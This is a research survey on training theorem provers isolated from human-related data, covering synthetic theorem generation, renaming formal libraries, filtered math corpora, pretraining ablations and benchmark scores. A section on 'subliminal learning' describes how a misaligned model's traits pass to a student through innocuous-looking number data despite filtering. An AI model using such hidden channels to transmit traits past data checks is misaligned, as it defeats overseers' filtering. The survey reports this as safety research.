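Later systems keep their best theorems. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a prover for propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The prover keeps a stack of formulas and starts with four possible actions, one to add each axiom to the stack and one to apply modus ponens to the top two formulas. To prove A → A, it adds the axiom A → (B → A) twice and the axiom (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) once, then applies modus ponens twice. Whenever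 a single formula remains on the stack, it is a theorem and becomes a training example and a future goal.

After each generation of training, the system turns a few theorems into new actions. It first discards theorems that are special cases of others. It then favours those it still has trouble proving, which it identifies with the estimate

p = (m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of times it has attempted the theorem and m the number of successes. A theorem with one success in eight attempts gets 0.2. Those with the lowest p go into the library first, because a difficult proof then becomes a single step.

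After six generations the library held 38 theorems. The prover had found tens of thousands in all, including 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5 on its highest setting solved about 23% of the same problems, but it had one attempt at each, whereas the prover's score counts everything it found in millions of steps. GPT-5 solved more when Ota and colleagues gave it the library as lemmas, so the theorems were useful to a system that hadn't found them.

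Ota and colleagues mention a similar 2025 system by Kasriel and colleagues that also reused its theorems. Its designers asked a language model to judge whether the theorems looked useful. This doesn't compromise the prover's isolation as long as the model's judgments aren't used in training.

Axioms yield an unlimited supply of theorems, but most are dull. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that systems that invent their own problems tend to drift toward artificially complicated theorems, even when built on large language models. They propose a measure of variety that such a system could try to increase. It is an open question whether this would lead the system to anything like modern mathematics.

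This data contains almost no information about people. Minimo's axiom files use names like `nat` and `inv`, which a script could replace with numbers. The choice of axioms would still reflect somebody's decision that groups were worth studying.

### Problems generated by rules

Random problems are much more useful if a fast program can work out their consequences. Trinh, Wu and colleagues used this idea to train AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover for plane geometry (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

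The data generator starts with a random diagram, built from simple constructions such as taking a midpoint. A deduction engine, a conventional program with fixed rules, then derives every fact it can about the diagram, such as equal angles or points on a common circle. For each fact, the generator traces the deductions back to find which parts of the diagram were needed. The problem is to prove the fact from those parts, and the traced deductions are the proof.

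Some geometry proofs need auxiliary constructions, which are points that do not appear in the statement. A proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, for example, may use two further points D and E. The deduction engine cannot add such points itself, so AlphaGeometry's network learns from the generated proofs to suggest them. On a new problem, the engine derives what it can, the network adds a point, and the engine runs again.

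Trinh and colleagues obtained 100 million different theorems with proofs from nearly a billion random diagrams. About 9 million of the theorems needed auxiliary points. The network had 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while its engine alone solved 14. The system still solved 21 with a fifth of the training data, so the amount of data was hardly the limiting factor.

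People chose the list of constructions and the deduction rules, so the data partly reflects what geometers care about. The list includes taking a triangle's centroid, and Trinh and colleagues think such constructions explain why the generator rediscovered well-known theorems. But most of the generated theorems lack the symmetry that people like, and none of the 30 test problems appeared in the generated data.

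A later result raises doubts about how much the network contributed. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, a prover with no neural network. HAGeo solved 25 of the same 30 problems by adding auxiliary points at random, and 28 with a set of simple heuristics. Hand-written heuristics had solved only 18 with AlphaGeometry's original engine, so much of the difference probably comes from the engine and the search. This is good news for anyone who wants isolation, because a program without a trained network has learned nothing about people.

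Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, kept the random diagrams but made them up to twice as large, and produced about 300 million theorems. Half of the proofs included auxiliary points, up from 9%. AlphaGeometry 2 was less isolated than its predecessor in other respects. Gemini translated problems from English, and succeeded on 33 of the 44 that the system's language could express. Some of the networks that suggested auxiliary points began as a Gemini model that Google had trained on public mathematics datasets.

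That choice allowed a direct comparison. A 3.3-billion-parameter network trained from scratch performed about as well on Olympiad problems as the Gemini model of the same size, and after 200 billion tokens their training losses had converged. The two suggested slightly different points, so using both helped. The full system, which combined several kinds of network, solved 42 of 50 Olympiad problems, while a version with the original from-scratch setup solved 38. An isolated team might recover some of that difference by combining several networks of its own.

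Chervonyi and colleagues also translated their training data into English and found that a network trained on it did no better or worse than one trained on the geometry language. Using Gemini's 300,000-token vocabulary instead of a small specialised one made no difference either. With this much data, a prover apparently gains nothing from English words in its vocabulary.

Plane geometry is unusually well suited to this method. Trinh and colleagues list what another subject would need: a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random premises, a strong deduction engine, and a way to trace conclusions back to premises. Combinatorics still lacked a mature formal description when they wrote, and most of mathematics has no engine that can derive all the interesting consequences of random premises in seconds.

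### Formal libraries without names or comments

Libraries of formal proofs cover far more subjects, but people have written few formal proofs. Poesia and colleagues estimate that the ProofPile dataset contains about 500 megabytes of them from five proof assistants, or roughly 150 million tokens at three or four characters per token. Holophrasm, which was trained only on Metamath's library, proved about 14% of the held-out theorems.

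These libraries also contain non-mathematical material. The example below is a formal Olympiad problem from the supplement to the AlphaProof paper by Hubert and colleagues. The task is to prove an inequality about four positive numbers that add up to 1. The header has been added in the style of a Mathlib file, with an invented author, and bracketed notes replace the English comment and parts of the statement.

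```lean
/-
Copyright (c) 2021 Ada Example. All rights reserved.
Released under Apache 2.0 license as described in the file LICENSE.
Authors: Ada Example
-/
import Mathlib

/-- (the problem in English) -/
theorem imo_2020_p2 (a b c d : ℝ) (hba : b ≤ a)
    -- (three more hypotheses)
    (habcd : a + b + c + d = 1) :
    -- (the inequality)
```

A network could learn something from almost every line.

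| Part of the file | What it discloses | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright header | A person's name, a year, and the fact that people own and license text | Deleted |
| English comment | Some English, including an instruction to the reader to prove something | Deleted |
| `imo_2020_p2` | A numbered problem in a yearly series | `t1` |
| `hba`, `habcd` | The author's way of naming hypotheses | `h1`, `h5` |
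| Lemma names in the proof, such as `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted` | English abbreviations and, in other lemmas, mathematicians' names | Numbers |
| The inequality | What the person who set the problem thought worth asking | Unchanged |

After cleaning, the full statement looks like this:

```lean
theorem t1 (x1 x2 x3 x4 : ℝ) (h1 : x2 ≤ x1) (h2 : x3 ≤ x2)
    (h3 : x4 ≤ x3) (h4 : 0 < x4) (h5 : x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 = 1) :
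    (x1 + 2 * x2 + 3 * x3 + 4 * x4) * x1 ^ x1 * x2 ^ x2 * x3 ^ x3 * x4 ^ x4 < 1
```

The problem still shows signs of design. The bound of 1 is the best possible, because the left side approaches 1 as x1 does. The ordering of the variables is also necessary, because without it x4 could be close to 1 and the left side close to 4. A random generator would rarely produce a problem with both properties. From thousands of such problems, a network could learn that bounds are usually tight and hypotheses usually necessary. This knowledge is useful for finding proofs, but it is also a small part of a model of humans.

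The selection of problems can reveal information that no single problem does. The Olympiad and Putnam problems that Hubert and colleagues list as internal tests of their translation system all come from even-numbered years. If a team trained its prover on problems from even years, with the year in each problem's name, and kept odd years for the final evaluation, the prover could use the last digit of the year to identify problems that were new to it. Replacing the names with random labels prevents this, but a prover might still recognise a competition problem by its style.

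Renaming is easy to automate. Lean's checks do not depend on which names users choose, so a script can replace every name consistently across the library, then translate the prover's output back before Lean checks it. The drawback is that names are informative. Anyone who knows the abbreviations can tell roughly what `geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted` states, but if it is renamed `lemma_48213`, the prover has to work from the formal statement. Encouragingly, AlphaGeometry 2 did equally well in two languages, but it had 300 million theorems to learn from. A prover trained on only a few hundred thousand proof steps from Mathlib may need the information in the names.

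### Filtered mathematical text

Ordinary mathematical writing is far more plentiful than formal proofs. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Nemotron-CC-Math* that less than 1% of Common Crawl is mathematical content, but this still amounts to more than a hundred billion tokens. The table gives the sizes of the main open collections.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Contents |
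|---|---|---|
| MathPile | 9.5 | Mostly research papers, with textbooks, reference sites and forums |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | Web pages |
| FineMath-3+ | 34 | Web pages |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 55 | OpenWebMath, research papers and mathematical code |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52 | The highest-scoring pages of the 3+ version |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133 | Web pages, cleaned by a general model |
| MegaMath-Web | 264 | Web pages |
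| MegaMath, all parts | 371 | Web pages, code and synthetic text |

The total for MegaMath comes from *DataOrchestra* (2026), a paper on preparing pretraining data, and the other sizes come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. The sizes cannot be added up because the collections overlap heavily. The Nvidia team took web addresses from four earlier collections, including MegaMath, and extracted the text again with better tools. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on the language model of that name, reports pooling MegaMath with several other sets to get about 344 billion tokens.

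Newer collections mostly rework the same pages. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) lists a refined version of MegaMath-Web with about 176 billion tokens, and refined versions of the two Nemotron sets with 68 billion and 47 billion. The supply of mathematical web text therefore seems to be growing much more slowly than the number of datasets.

Extracting mathematical text accurately can matter more than collecting more of it, and many older collections had lost or garbled the equations. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter general model on different data mixes, each with 30% of its data from a different mathematics collection. After 300 billion tokens, the model trained with Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ scored 44.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.6% for the model trained with the larger MegaMath-Web.

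These pages are a problem for isolation because of where they come from. Discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and educational pages are the most common sources in Nemotron-CC-Math. One forum, Math Help Forum, supplied 8.5 million documents, about 8% of the total. Even if every thread is about algebra, predicting such a forum well involves fairly direct human modelling, because the network has to anticipate what confuses students, how they ask for help and when the volunteers lose patience.

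The filter also lets through pages on other subjects. GradeSaver, a site known for its study guides to novels, supplied more than half a million documents. When the team had a language model classify 150,000 random documents, about 4% did not fit mathematics, physics, statistics, chemistry, economics or computer science. Economics counted as on topic, although it is largely about human behaviour. If the off-topic pages are of average length, they contain about 5.5 billion tokens in the larger version, almost as much text as the research papers that Lample and colleagues used to pretrain HyperTree Proof Search.

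Changing only the mathematics collection also changed the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They ranged from 65.2% with OpenWebMath to 68.2% with Nemotron-CC-Math-3+. Scores on the science and mathematics part varied even more, so the overall difference is weak evidence that the pages taught the model about people. But it shows that text chosen for mathematics affects more than mathematical ability.

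A stricter team could keep only papers and textbooks, and strip out author names, acknowledgements and references. This would remove the conversations but also most of the training data, and textbooks would be especially scarce. K2-V2's developers took only the textbooks from MathPile, which came to about 4,000 books and 42 million tokens. Stripped papers would also still contain phrases like "the reader may check" and complaints that an earlier proof was hard to follow.

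### Code with mathematics

Some developers add computer code, which is highly structured and plentiful. MegaMath's code portion has about 28.1 billion tokens, according to *K2-V2*. A small language model selected code related to mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and scientific computing from eleven programming languages in a large public collection.

AlphaProof is the strongest example of a prover pretrained on code and mathematics. On a set of formalised Olympiad problems, it solved 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, using its largest computing budget. These figures do not show how much pretraining on code contributed.

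Cleaning removes only some of the information about computers in code. A script can delete comments and text in quotation marks, but names such as `password` or `send_email` remain, as does the logic of programs that open files and connect to servers. Restricting the selection to numerical code would exclude most of this. Mathematical web pages also include some code, so a team that uses them will get code even if it doesn't select any. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues counted about 4.3 million documents with code snippets in the larger Nemotron set, and they credit these with improving the model's programming.

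### Data that general models write

A prover that shares no weights with a general model can still learn from that model's output. If the general model only translates problems into formal statements, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, a script can remove comments and rename variables, leaving little besides the mathematics. The same script can clean complete formal proofs, although the choice of steps would still reflect the general model's style. English reasoning is much harder to clean, because the explanation is what the prover is meant to learn.

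General models also process some collections that look like plain web text. Nvidia passed every page of Nemotron-CC-Math through Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, to remove menus, standardise equations and correct typing errors. This kind of cleaning mostly removes information, but a model that rewrites a proof to explain it more clearly can add information from its own training.

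*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) suggests how much a rewritten dataset depends on the model used to produce it. MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max is a collection of web documents that Llama 3.1 70B selected and rewrote. The LLM-jp team worried that Llama's licence might conflict with an open release, so they repeated the procedure with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The number of documents rose from 69 million to 83 million, but the average length fell from about 1,140 tokens to 810. Both collections came from the same web archive by nearly the same procedure, so the change of model probably explains much of the difference.

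### Subliminal learning

Training data can also transmit a trait that isn't visible in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. They found similar effects with code and written mathematical reasoning. A misaligned model could also pass on some of its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

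The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both begin with weights θ, and fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ + δ, where δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

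Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it usually moves closer, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ and the argument would fail.

A prover trained from its own random weights does not meet this condition when Gemini or Qwen writes its data. Many provers built on general models may meet it, but they have already inherited the base model's knowledge. A team building an isolated prover could still create the problem by accident if it taught English to one copy of the prover, so that the copy could translate problems, and then trained another copy on the translations. The two copies would share a starting point, and some of what the translator had learned might pass to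 the prover through purely formal statements. Training the translator from separate random weights would avoid this.

### Filtering a subject out before pretraining

Filters work on a well-defined subject. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

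The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed material, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. By contrast, Chung and colleagues had revived Goedel-Prover's tool use with 100 examples. This strongly supports controlling what a network learns in the first place. But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt, so a prover with a search tool would also need limits on its inputs.

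A detailed laboratory procedure is hard to work out from the rest of biology, so a model that never reads it will probably not know it. Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove, because a model can pick it up from almost any text. Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the documents it should remove, and that its mistakes are independent. If a fact appears in k documents, the chance that at least one survives is

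1 − 0.99ᵏ

A filter that removes 99% of the relevant documents can work well against rare technical knowledge but do little against common knowledge of human behaviour. If the filter misses each document independently, the chance that at least one copy gets through is about 5% for a protocol described in five documents. For a fact found in 500 documents, the chance is over 99%, and an average of five copies get through. The fact that students ask for help when they are stuck appears in millions of forum threads, so tens of thousands of those threads would remain.

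O'Brien and colleagues wanted a useful general model that lacked knowledge of one dangerous subject, so their filter could leave in almost everything else. They did not try to remove knowledge of people in general. A filter for any sign of human thought would have to reject nearly all web text, including most of its mathematics. It would also be hard to test, because there is no agreed list of questions that a model with no knowledge of people should fail.

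A team building an isolated prover would do better to specify what may enter the training data than to list what may not. For formal mathematics, a program can enforce such a rule exactly by parsing each file, keeping the statements and proofs, and replacing every name. A forum thread about an integral can't be filtered this exactly, because it follows no formal grammar and often mixes the mathematics with information about the person asking in the same sentence.

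## How much performance an isolated prover gives up

Few experiments have changed a prover's pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. The clearest, and one of the oldest, is in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020). It compared versions of GPT-f, OpenAI's prover for Metamath, that had different pretraining but the same training on proofs. Pretraining on web text helped, and adding mathematical text helped more. But no version was pretrained on mathematical text alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance an isolated prover would lose.

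### The GPT-f experiment

Each version was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with either 160 million or about 700 million parameters. One version of each size started proof training from random weights. The others first trained on 260 billion tokens of web text from Common Crawl. Some then trained on 16 billion more tokens, either of GitHub code or of WebMath, a mixture of equal parts code, mathematics papers and pages from the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange. Polu and Sutskever then fine-tuned every version on about a billion tokens of Metamath proof steps, repeating them until the network stopped improving at predicting unseen steps.

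Each version ran the same search on about 1,000 theorems kept out of training. For each goal, the network proposed 32 proof steps and a checker discarded the invalid ones. The search then moved to the open goal reached by the most probable steps. Each theorem got four searches of up to 128 goals each. With the larger network, this took about one GPU-hour per theorem.

| Pretraining | 160 million parameters (% proved) | 700 million parameters (% proved) |
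|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96 | 31.58 |
| Common Crawl | 32.34 | 39.61 |
| Common Crawl, then GitHub | 33.61 | 41.55 |
| Common Crawl, then WebMath | 34.79 | 42.56 |

With 1,000 theorems, the standard error of a score near 40% is about 1.5 percentage points. The 11-point gap between the top and bottom rows at 700 million parameters is therefore much too large to be chance. The one-point difference between GitHub and WebMath is about ten theorems and could easily be chance, although the two rank in the same order at both model sizes.

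Pretraining helped the larger network more. WebMath's advantage over no pretraining was 5.8 points at 160 million parameters and 11.0 at 700 million. The larger network outperformed the smaller one by only 2.6 points without pretraining, but by 7.8 with WebMath. This is probably because formal proofs are scarce. The networks without pretraining went through the same billion tokens about 18 times, and a larger network can use its extra capacity to memorise so little text. With pretraining, the network learns something more general first.

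Making the pretrained network larger eventually stopped helping. A 1.5-billion-parameter model pretrained on WebMath scored 42.39%, no better than the one half its size, and Polu and Sutskever suspected that the Metamath library was too small for it. The gap between isolated and pretrained provers could therefore be wider or narrower today, since a modern prover may have a thousand times as many parameters but also has far more formal proofs to learn from.

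Polu and Sutskever thought pretraining helped because the network developed features useful for formal reasoning. Many of these were probably shallow, such as tracking brackets and repeated symbols, and a network could learn them from almost any structured text. They took WebMath's lead over GitHub as a sign that some features were more elaborate, but that lead was only one point and could be due to chance.

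These results are a limited test of isolation, mainly because the GitHub and WebMath versions both started from the Common Crawl weights. Unlike them, the unpretrained version had seen no text about the world, but it had also seen 276 billion fewer tokens in total. To separate the effects of these two differences, someone would have to train a network on 276 billion tokens of mathematics alone, then give it the same proof training.

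This experiment was hardly possible in 2020. WebMath held only 35 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, and its Math StackExchange part was so small that the network probably went through it eight or more times. Today's largest collections of mathematical web text, code and synthetic text are big enough. HyperTree Proof Search has come closest so far, reporting better results from pretraining on mathematics papers alone.

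### Other comparisons of pretraining text

Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, applied GPT-f's method to Lean. To make up for the shortage of proofs, they extracted nine kinds of extra training exercise from the proof terms behind Mathlib's theorems, such as filling in a missing part of a term or predicting which lemma comes next. An 837-million-parameter network pretrained on WebMath proved 32.2% of 3,071 held-out theorems without these exercises and 48.4% with them.

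A version trained on most of the exercises but without WebMath had a success rate of 40.4%, compared with 46.0% for the matching version with WebMath. The weaker version still started from a model pretrained on GPT-3's English text, so this comparison, like the GPT-f experiment, measures how much it helps to add mathematics to general text. It doesn't measure how much performance a prover would lose without the general text.

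Han and colleagues' error measurements are more encouraging for isolation. They measured each network's error in predicting the tactics in unseen human proofs. Leaving out WebMath raised this error from 1.02 to 1.59 without the exercises, but only from 0.93 to 1.02 with them. The exercises, which were extracted from formal proofs, had apparently replaced most of what WebMath contributed to predicting tactics, although the gap of 5.6 points in theorems proved remained. Han and colleagues concluded that the exercises complement WebMath rather than replace it. An isolated team could generate all of the exercises from a library with its names removed, except the one in which the network guesses what a human author called a theorem.

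*NaturalProofs* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the most one-sided result in favour of language pretraining, though its task involved no formal proofs. Given a theorem in ordinary mathematical English, a network had to rank tens of thousands of definitions and theorems by how likely the proof was to cite them. The score, mean average precision, is 100 if the cited items always come first. On theorems from ProofWiki, the general language model BERT scored 16.99 after fine-tuning. The same network trained from random weights scored 0.04, the same as random ranking.

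A simple method based on matching words scored 6.19, so the network without pretraining had failed to learn the task at all. It had to learn both English and mathematics from only about 12,000 ProofWiki theorems. This shows that pretraining is essential for learning to read English from so little data, but a prover that receives formal statements doesn't have to read English.

*Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025) compares models that find useful lemmas for a proof in Lean. Several models pretrained on natural language did poorly even after fine-tuning on Lean. A model with its own tokenizer and Lean-based pretraining did best in every split of theorems the team used for training and testing. The models also differed in design, so the pretraining text may not explain the whole gap, and finding a lemma is only part of proving a theorem.

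The cleanest recent comparison is from AlphaGeometry 2, where formal data was plentiful and a network trained from scratch matched a Gemini model of the same size. Together with the GPT-f results, this suggests that general pretraining matters most when formal data is scarce, as it is in most of mathematics.

For Lean, the best recent matched experiment can't settle the question because every model in it already had general pretraining. In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave some of Alibaba's Qwen models an extra 33.7 billion tokens of material about proving theorems, then fine-tuned models with and without this extra training on the same proof attempts. The extra stage raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by an average of 13.7 points over three tests, with one attempt per problem. For the newer Qwen3.5 models, with eight attempts per problem, the gains over five tests ranged from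 0.3 to 3.0 points. Newer general models may already have learned more of what this stage teaches, though the extra attempts could also have narrowed the gap. Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of Lean provers in which one version was trained on general text and the other on an equal amount of mathematics.

### What reinforcement learning can recover

A prover that starts out weaker can catch up by learning from its own attempts. Polu and Sutskever tried an early form of this, adding GPT-f's successful proofs to its training data and teaching it to predict which goals it would solve. Two rounds raised the smaller WebMath network from 34.79% to 40.70% and the larger one from 42.56% to 47.21%. The smaller network's gain of 5.9 points was about the same as its gain from all its pretraining. They did not try the method on a network without pretraining, so the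 result doesn't show whether such a network would have caught up or improved at the same rate.

A poor starting point slows reinforcement learning down, because a prover learns only from problems it sometimes solves. In the method used for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, if all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every attempt has the same reward and none of them changes the network. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

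1 − (1 − p)³²

This probability is about 28% if p is 1 in 100, but only 3% if p is 1 in 1,000. A prover with a tenth of the success rate on hard problems therefore gets something to learn from about a tenth as often. For *Seed-Prover 1.5*, ByteDance's developers avoided wasting effort by dropping any problem that the fine-tuned model could not prove under any form of prompt, and any it had already proved more than three times.

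An isolated team could start with easier problems and work up, use search to raise the success rate, or learn from the intermediate results of failed searches, as Minimo did. It would also need a growing supply of problems, because a prover trained on a fixed collection of theorems eventually runs out of new things to learn, as Han and colleagues point out. AlphaProof had tens of millions of statements and reached a very high level without pretraining on the general web. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make up for much of what narrow pretraining leaves out, although the problems were translated by Gemini, which was trained on web data.

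Researchers can measure the effect of reinforcement learning separately for at least one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. According to *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), it is the only widely benchmarked Lean prover trained with reinforcement learning whose developers also released a version without it. A pair of provers that differed only in pretraining text would be much more useful for judging the effect of domain isolation.

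### Scores on shared tests

The provers trained only on formal data predate today's benchmarks, so they have no scores on them. On Metamath, Holophrasm proved about 14% of held-out theorems, and its successor MetaGen-IL raised that to 21.16% in 2020. GPT-f's small network, without pretraining, proved 29.22% when trained only on the human-written library. The DeepHOL line of provers reached up to 70% in HOL Light, but this doesn't show that they are stronger, because one HOL Light tactic can replace dozens of Metamath steps.

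The table compares NanoProof with other provers on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka report NanoProof's score, which comes from the half of the problems that developers keep for final tests. Zhu and colleagues list the other scores.

| System | Year | Starting point | miniF2F (%) | PutnamBench (%) | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 2026 | Random weights | 50.8 | Not tested | 16 searches |
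| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | General base model | 82.4 | 3.3 | 32 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 2025 | General base model | 85.8 | 5.0 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | General model used directly | 77.9 | 5.8 | 32 |
| daVinci-Prover, 9 billion parameters | 2026 | General base model | 93.9 | 24.9 | 8, with Lean tools |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | General model used directly | 95.9 | 39.7 | 8, with Lean tools |

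MiniF2F no longer separates the strongest systems. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% for the first Seed-Prover, from 2025. They say NanoProof isn't yet good enough for PutnamBench or the International Mathematical Olympiad. NanoProof is tiny, though, and used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, so its score is closer to a lower bound on what this approach can achieve than an upper bound.

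PutnamBench went from almost unsolved to fully solved in two years. When its developers announced it on Lean Zulip in July 2024, the methods they had tried had solved one of 640 Lean problems. Breen and colleagues give the standings as of November 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 of 660 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 with 184 attempts at each. Ax-Prover, running on Claude, had solved 92 in a single run per problem, with up to 400 calls to the model. Seed-Prover had solved 329. Hilbert, which combines a general model with a specialist prover, led with 462, but by Breen and colleagues' interpretation it made an average of 1,840 calls to its component models per problem.

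A month later, a commercial system had solved 637 of the problems, which by then numbered 672, at about $54 and five hours each, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025). By 25 August 2026, the same system had solved all 672. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) gives averages of about $74 and just over six hours per problem. The most expensive proof cost $1,469.

New contest problems are a better test than old ones because a model can't have seen their solutions. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that a team of AI agents solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. The company's prover now leads Lean's ranking for harder formalisation problems, with 264 solved.

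AlphaProof's main result also comes from a live contest, the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it and AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point short of a gold medal. Some problems took up to three days. No other prover pretrained without general web text has come close.

General models reached gold-medal level a year later without Lean. By 2026 a model with downloadable weights could do it too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote, criticised and revised proofs in ordinary language. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. It used about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 per problem.

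Nemotron's own checks and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards both put the total at about 32 points, and the two points above the official score came entirely from those two problems. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. A proof kernel would not have accepted an incomplete proof, however convincing it looked, so a formal prover with a lower score may still be more useful to someone who can't check the proofs.

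### Why the scores do not measure the effect of internet text

NanoProof scores 45 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on miniF2F, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone, because the general model is also far larger and had vastly more training of every kind. Even provers fine-tuned from smaller general models have an advantage that their reported training budgets don't show, because those budgets leave out the training of the base model.

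Differences in the number of attempts also distort comparisons. GPT-f's best version proved 42.9% of its validation theorems with two searches per theorem and 56.5% with 32. That 13.6-point difference is larger than the whole effect of pretraining in the controlled experiment.

Nor can readers correct for attempts with a simple formula. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 22.8% of PutnamBench with one attempt per problem. If it had the same chance of success on every problem, eight attempts would solve

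1 − (1 − 0.228)⁸ ≈ 87%

The actual figure was 39.7%, because the model solves some problems easily and others almost never. Readers can't convert a 1,024-attempt score into a single-attempt score unless the developers publish results for each problem.

Tools account for another part of the general models' lead. Breen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 proved 5% of a sample of competition problems in a single try without tools, and 51% when it could use Lean tools and revise its work. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a search tool for Mathlib raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on a set of hard algebra problems from 19% to 29%. Internet text may help a model use such tools well, but an isolated prover could also have a lemma search and error messages from Lean without web access.

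How the provers compare on cost depends heavily on the evaluation protocol. Breen and colleagues spent about 30 cents per problem to run the specialist, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, once and about $4 to run Ax-Prover. At 1,024 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would have cost about $307 per problem. It therefore looks cheap when each prover gets one attempt, but very expensive when the comparison uses their published PutnamBench scores.

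Breen and colleagues also tested the provers outside competition mathematics. Ax-Prover proved 64% of a set of abstract algebra exercises and 96% of a set of theorems from quantum theory, while the specialist DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 24% and 61%. The quantum theorems depend on definitions that are not in Mathlib, so each file includes its own. Breen and colleagues think DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did worse because it had not trained on such definitions. But it started from a general model with a great deal of physics in its pretraining, so internet text did not prevent the problem. An isolated team might do better by training on problems that introduce new definitions, which a program can generate in large numbers.

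Differences between tests also make scores harder to compare. Kripner and Straka quote a miniF2F score of 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts, while Zhu and colleagues list 85.8% for its largest version with the same number. A different version of Lean or corrected problem statements could explain the gap. Leaked problems are a more serious concern for models with undisclosed pretraining text. ProofBench, a test that Epoch AI describes, avoids some of this risk by keeping its 100 graduate and advanced undergraduate problems private. It also gives every model a Mathlib search tool and at most 40 turns per problem. An isolated prover would need a score on a test like this before anyone could say how far behind it was.

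### Whether anyone would choose a weaker prover

A prover without general knowledge may be safer but make no difference, because people use a stronger one instead. Rohin Shah made this argument about AI systems in general in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay. An AI system could behave in many ways, and its developers need information to select the behaviour they want. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what people want. A system that does this well understands people, so keeping human models out of a system limits how useful it can be.

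Part of this argument doesn't apply to a theorem prover, because the formal statement specifies exactly what counts as success, and the person who writes it supplies all the information about what people want. Shah accepted that tools with formal specifications might be an exception but expected them to be of limited use. The scores partly support that expectation, since general models can also choose the lemmas, write the definitions and explain the result, which is much of the work in a large project.

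Shah also asked when a developer could accept lower performance. Strong international agreement would make this possible, as would a single developer being so far ahead that it didn't have to worry about rivals. Without either, isolation would protect only the people who chose it. In a later discussion of STEM AI, one commenter objected that nobody had explained how such a system would stop somebody else from building an unrestricted one the following year. Another replied that a good sandbox would reduce performance so little that even selfish developers would use it. A further objection was that this would hold only until they wanted the system to do something like improve medicine.

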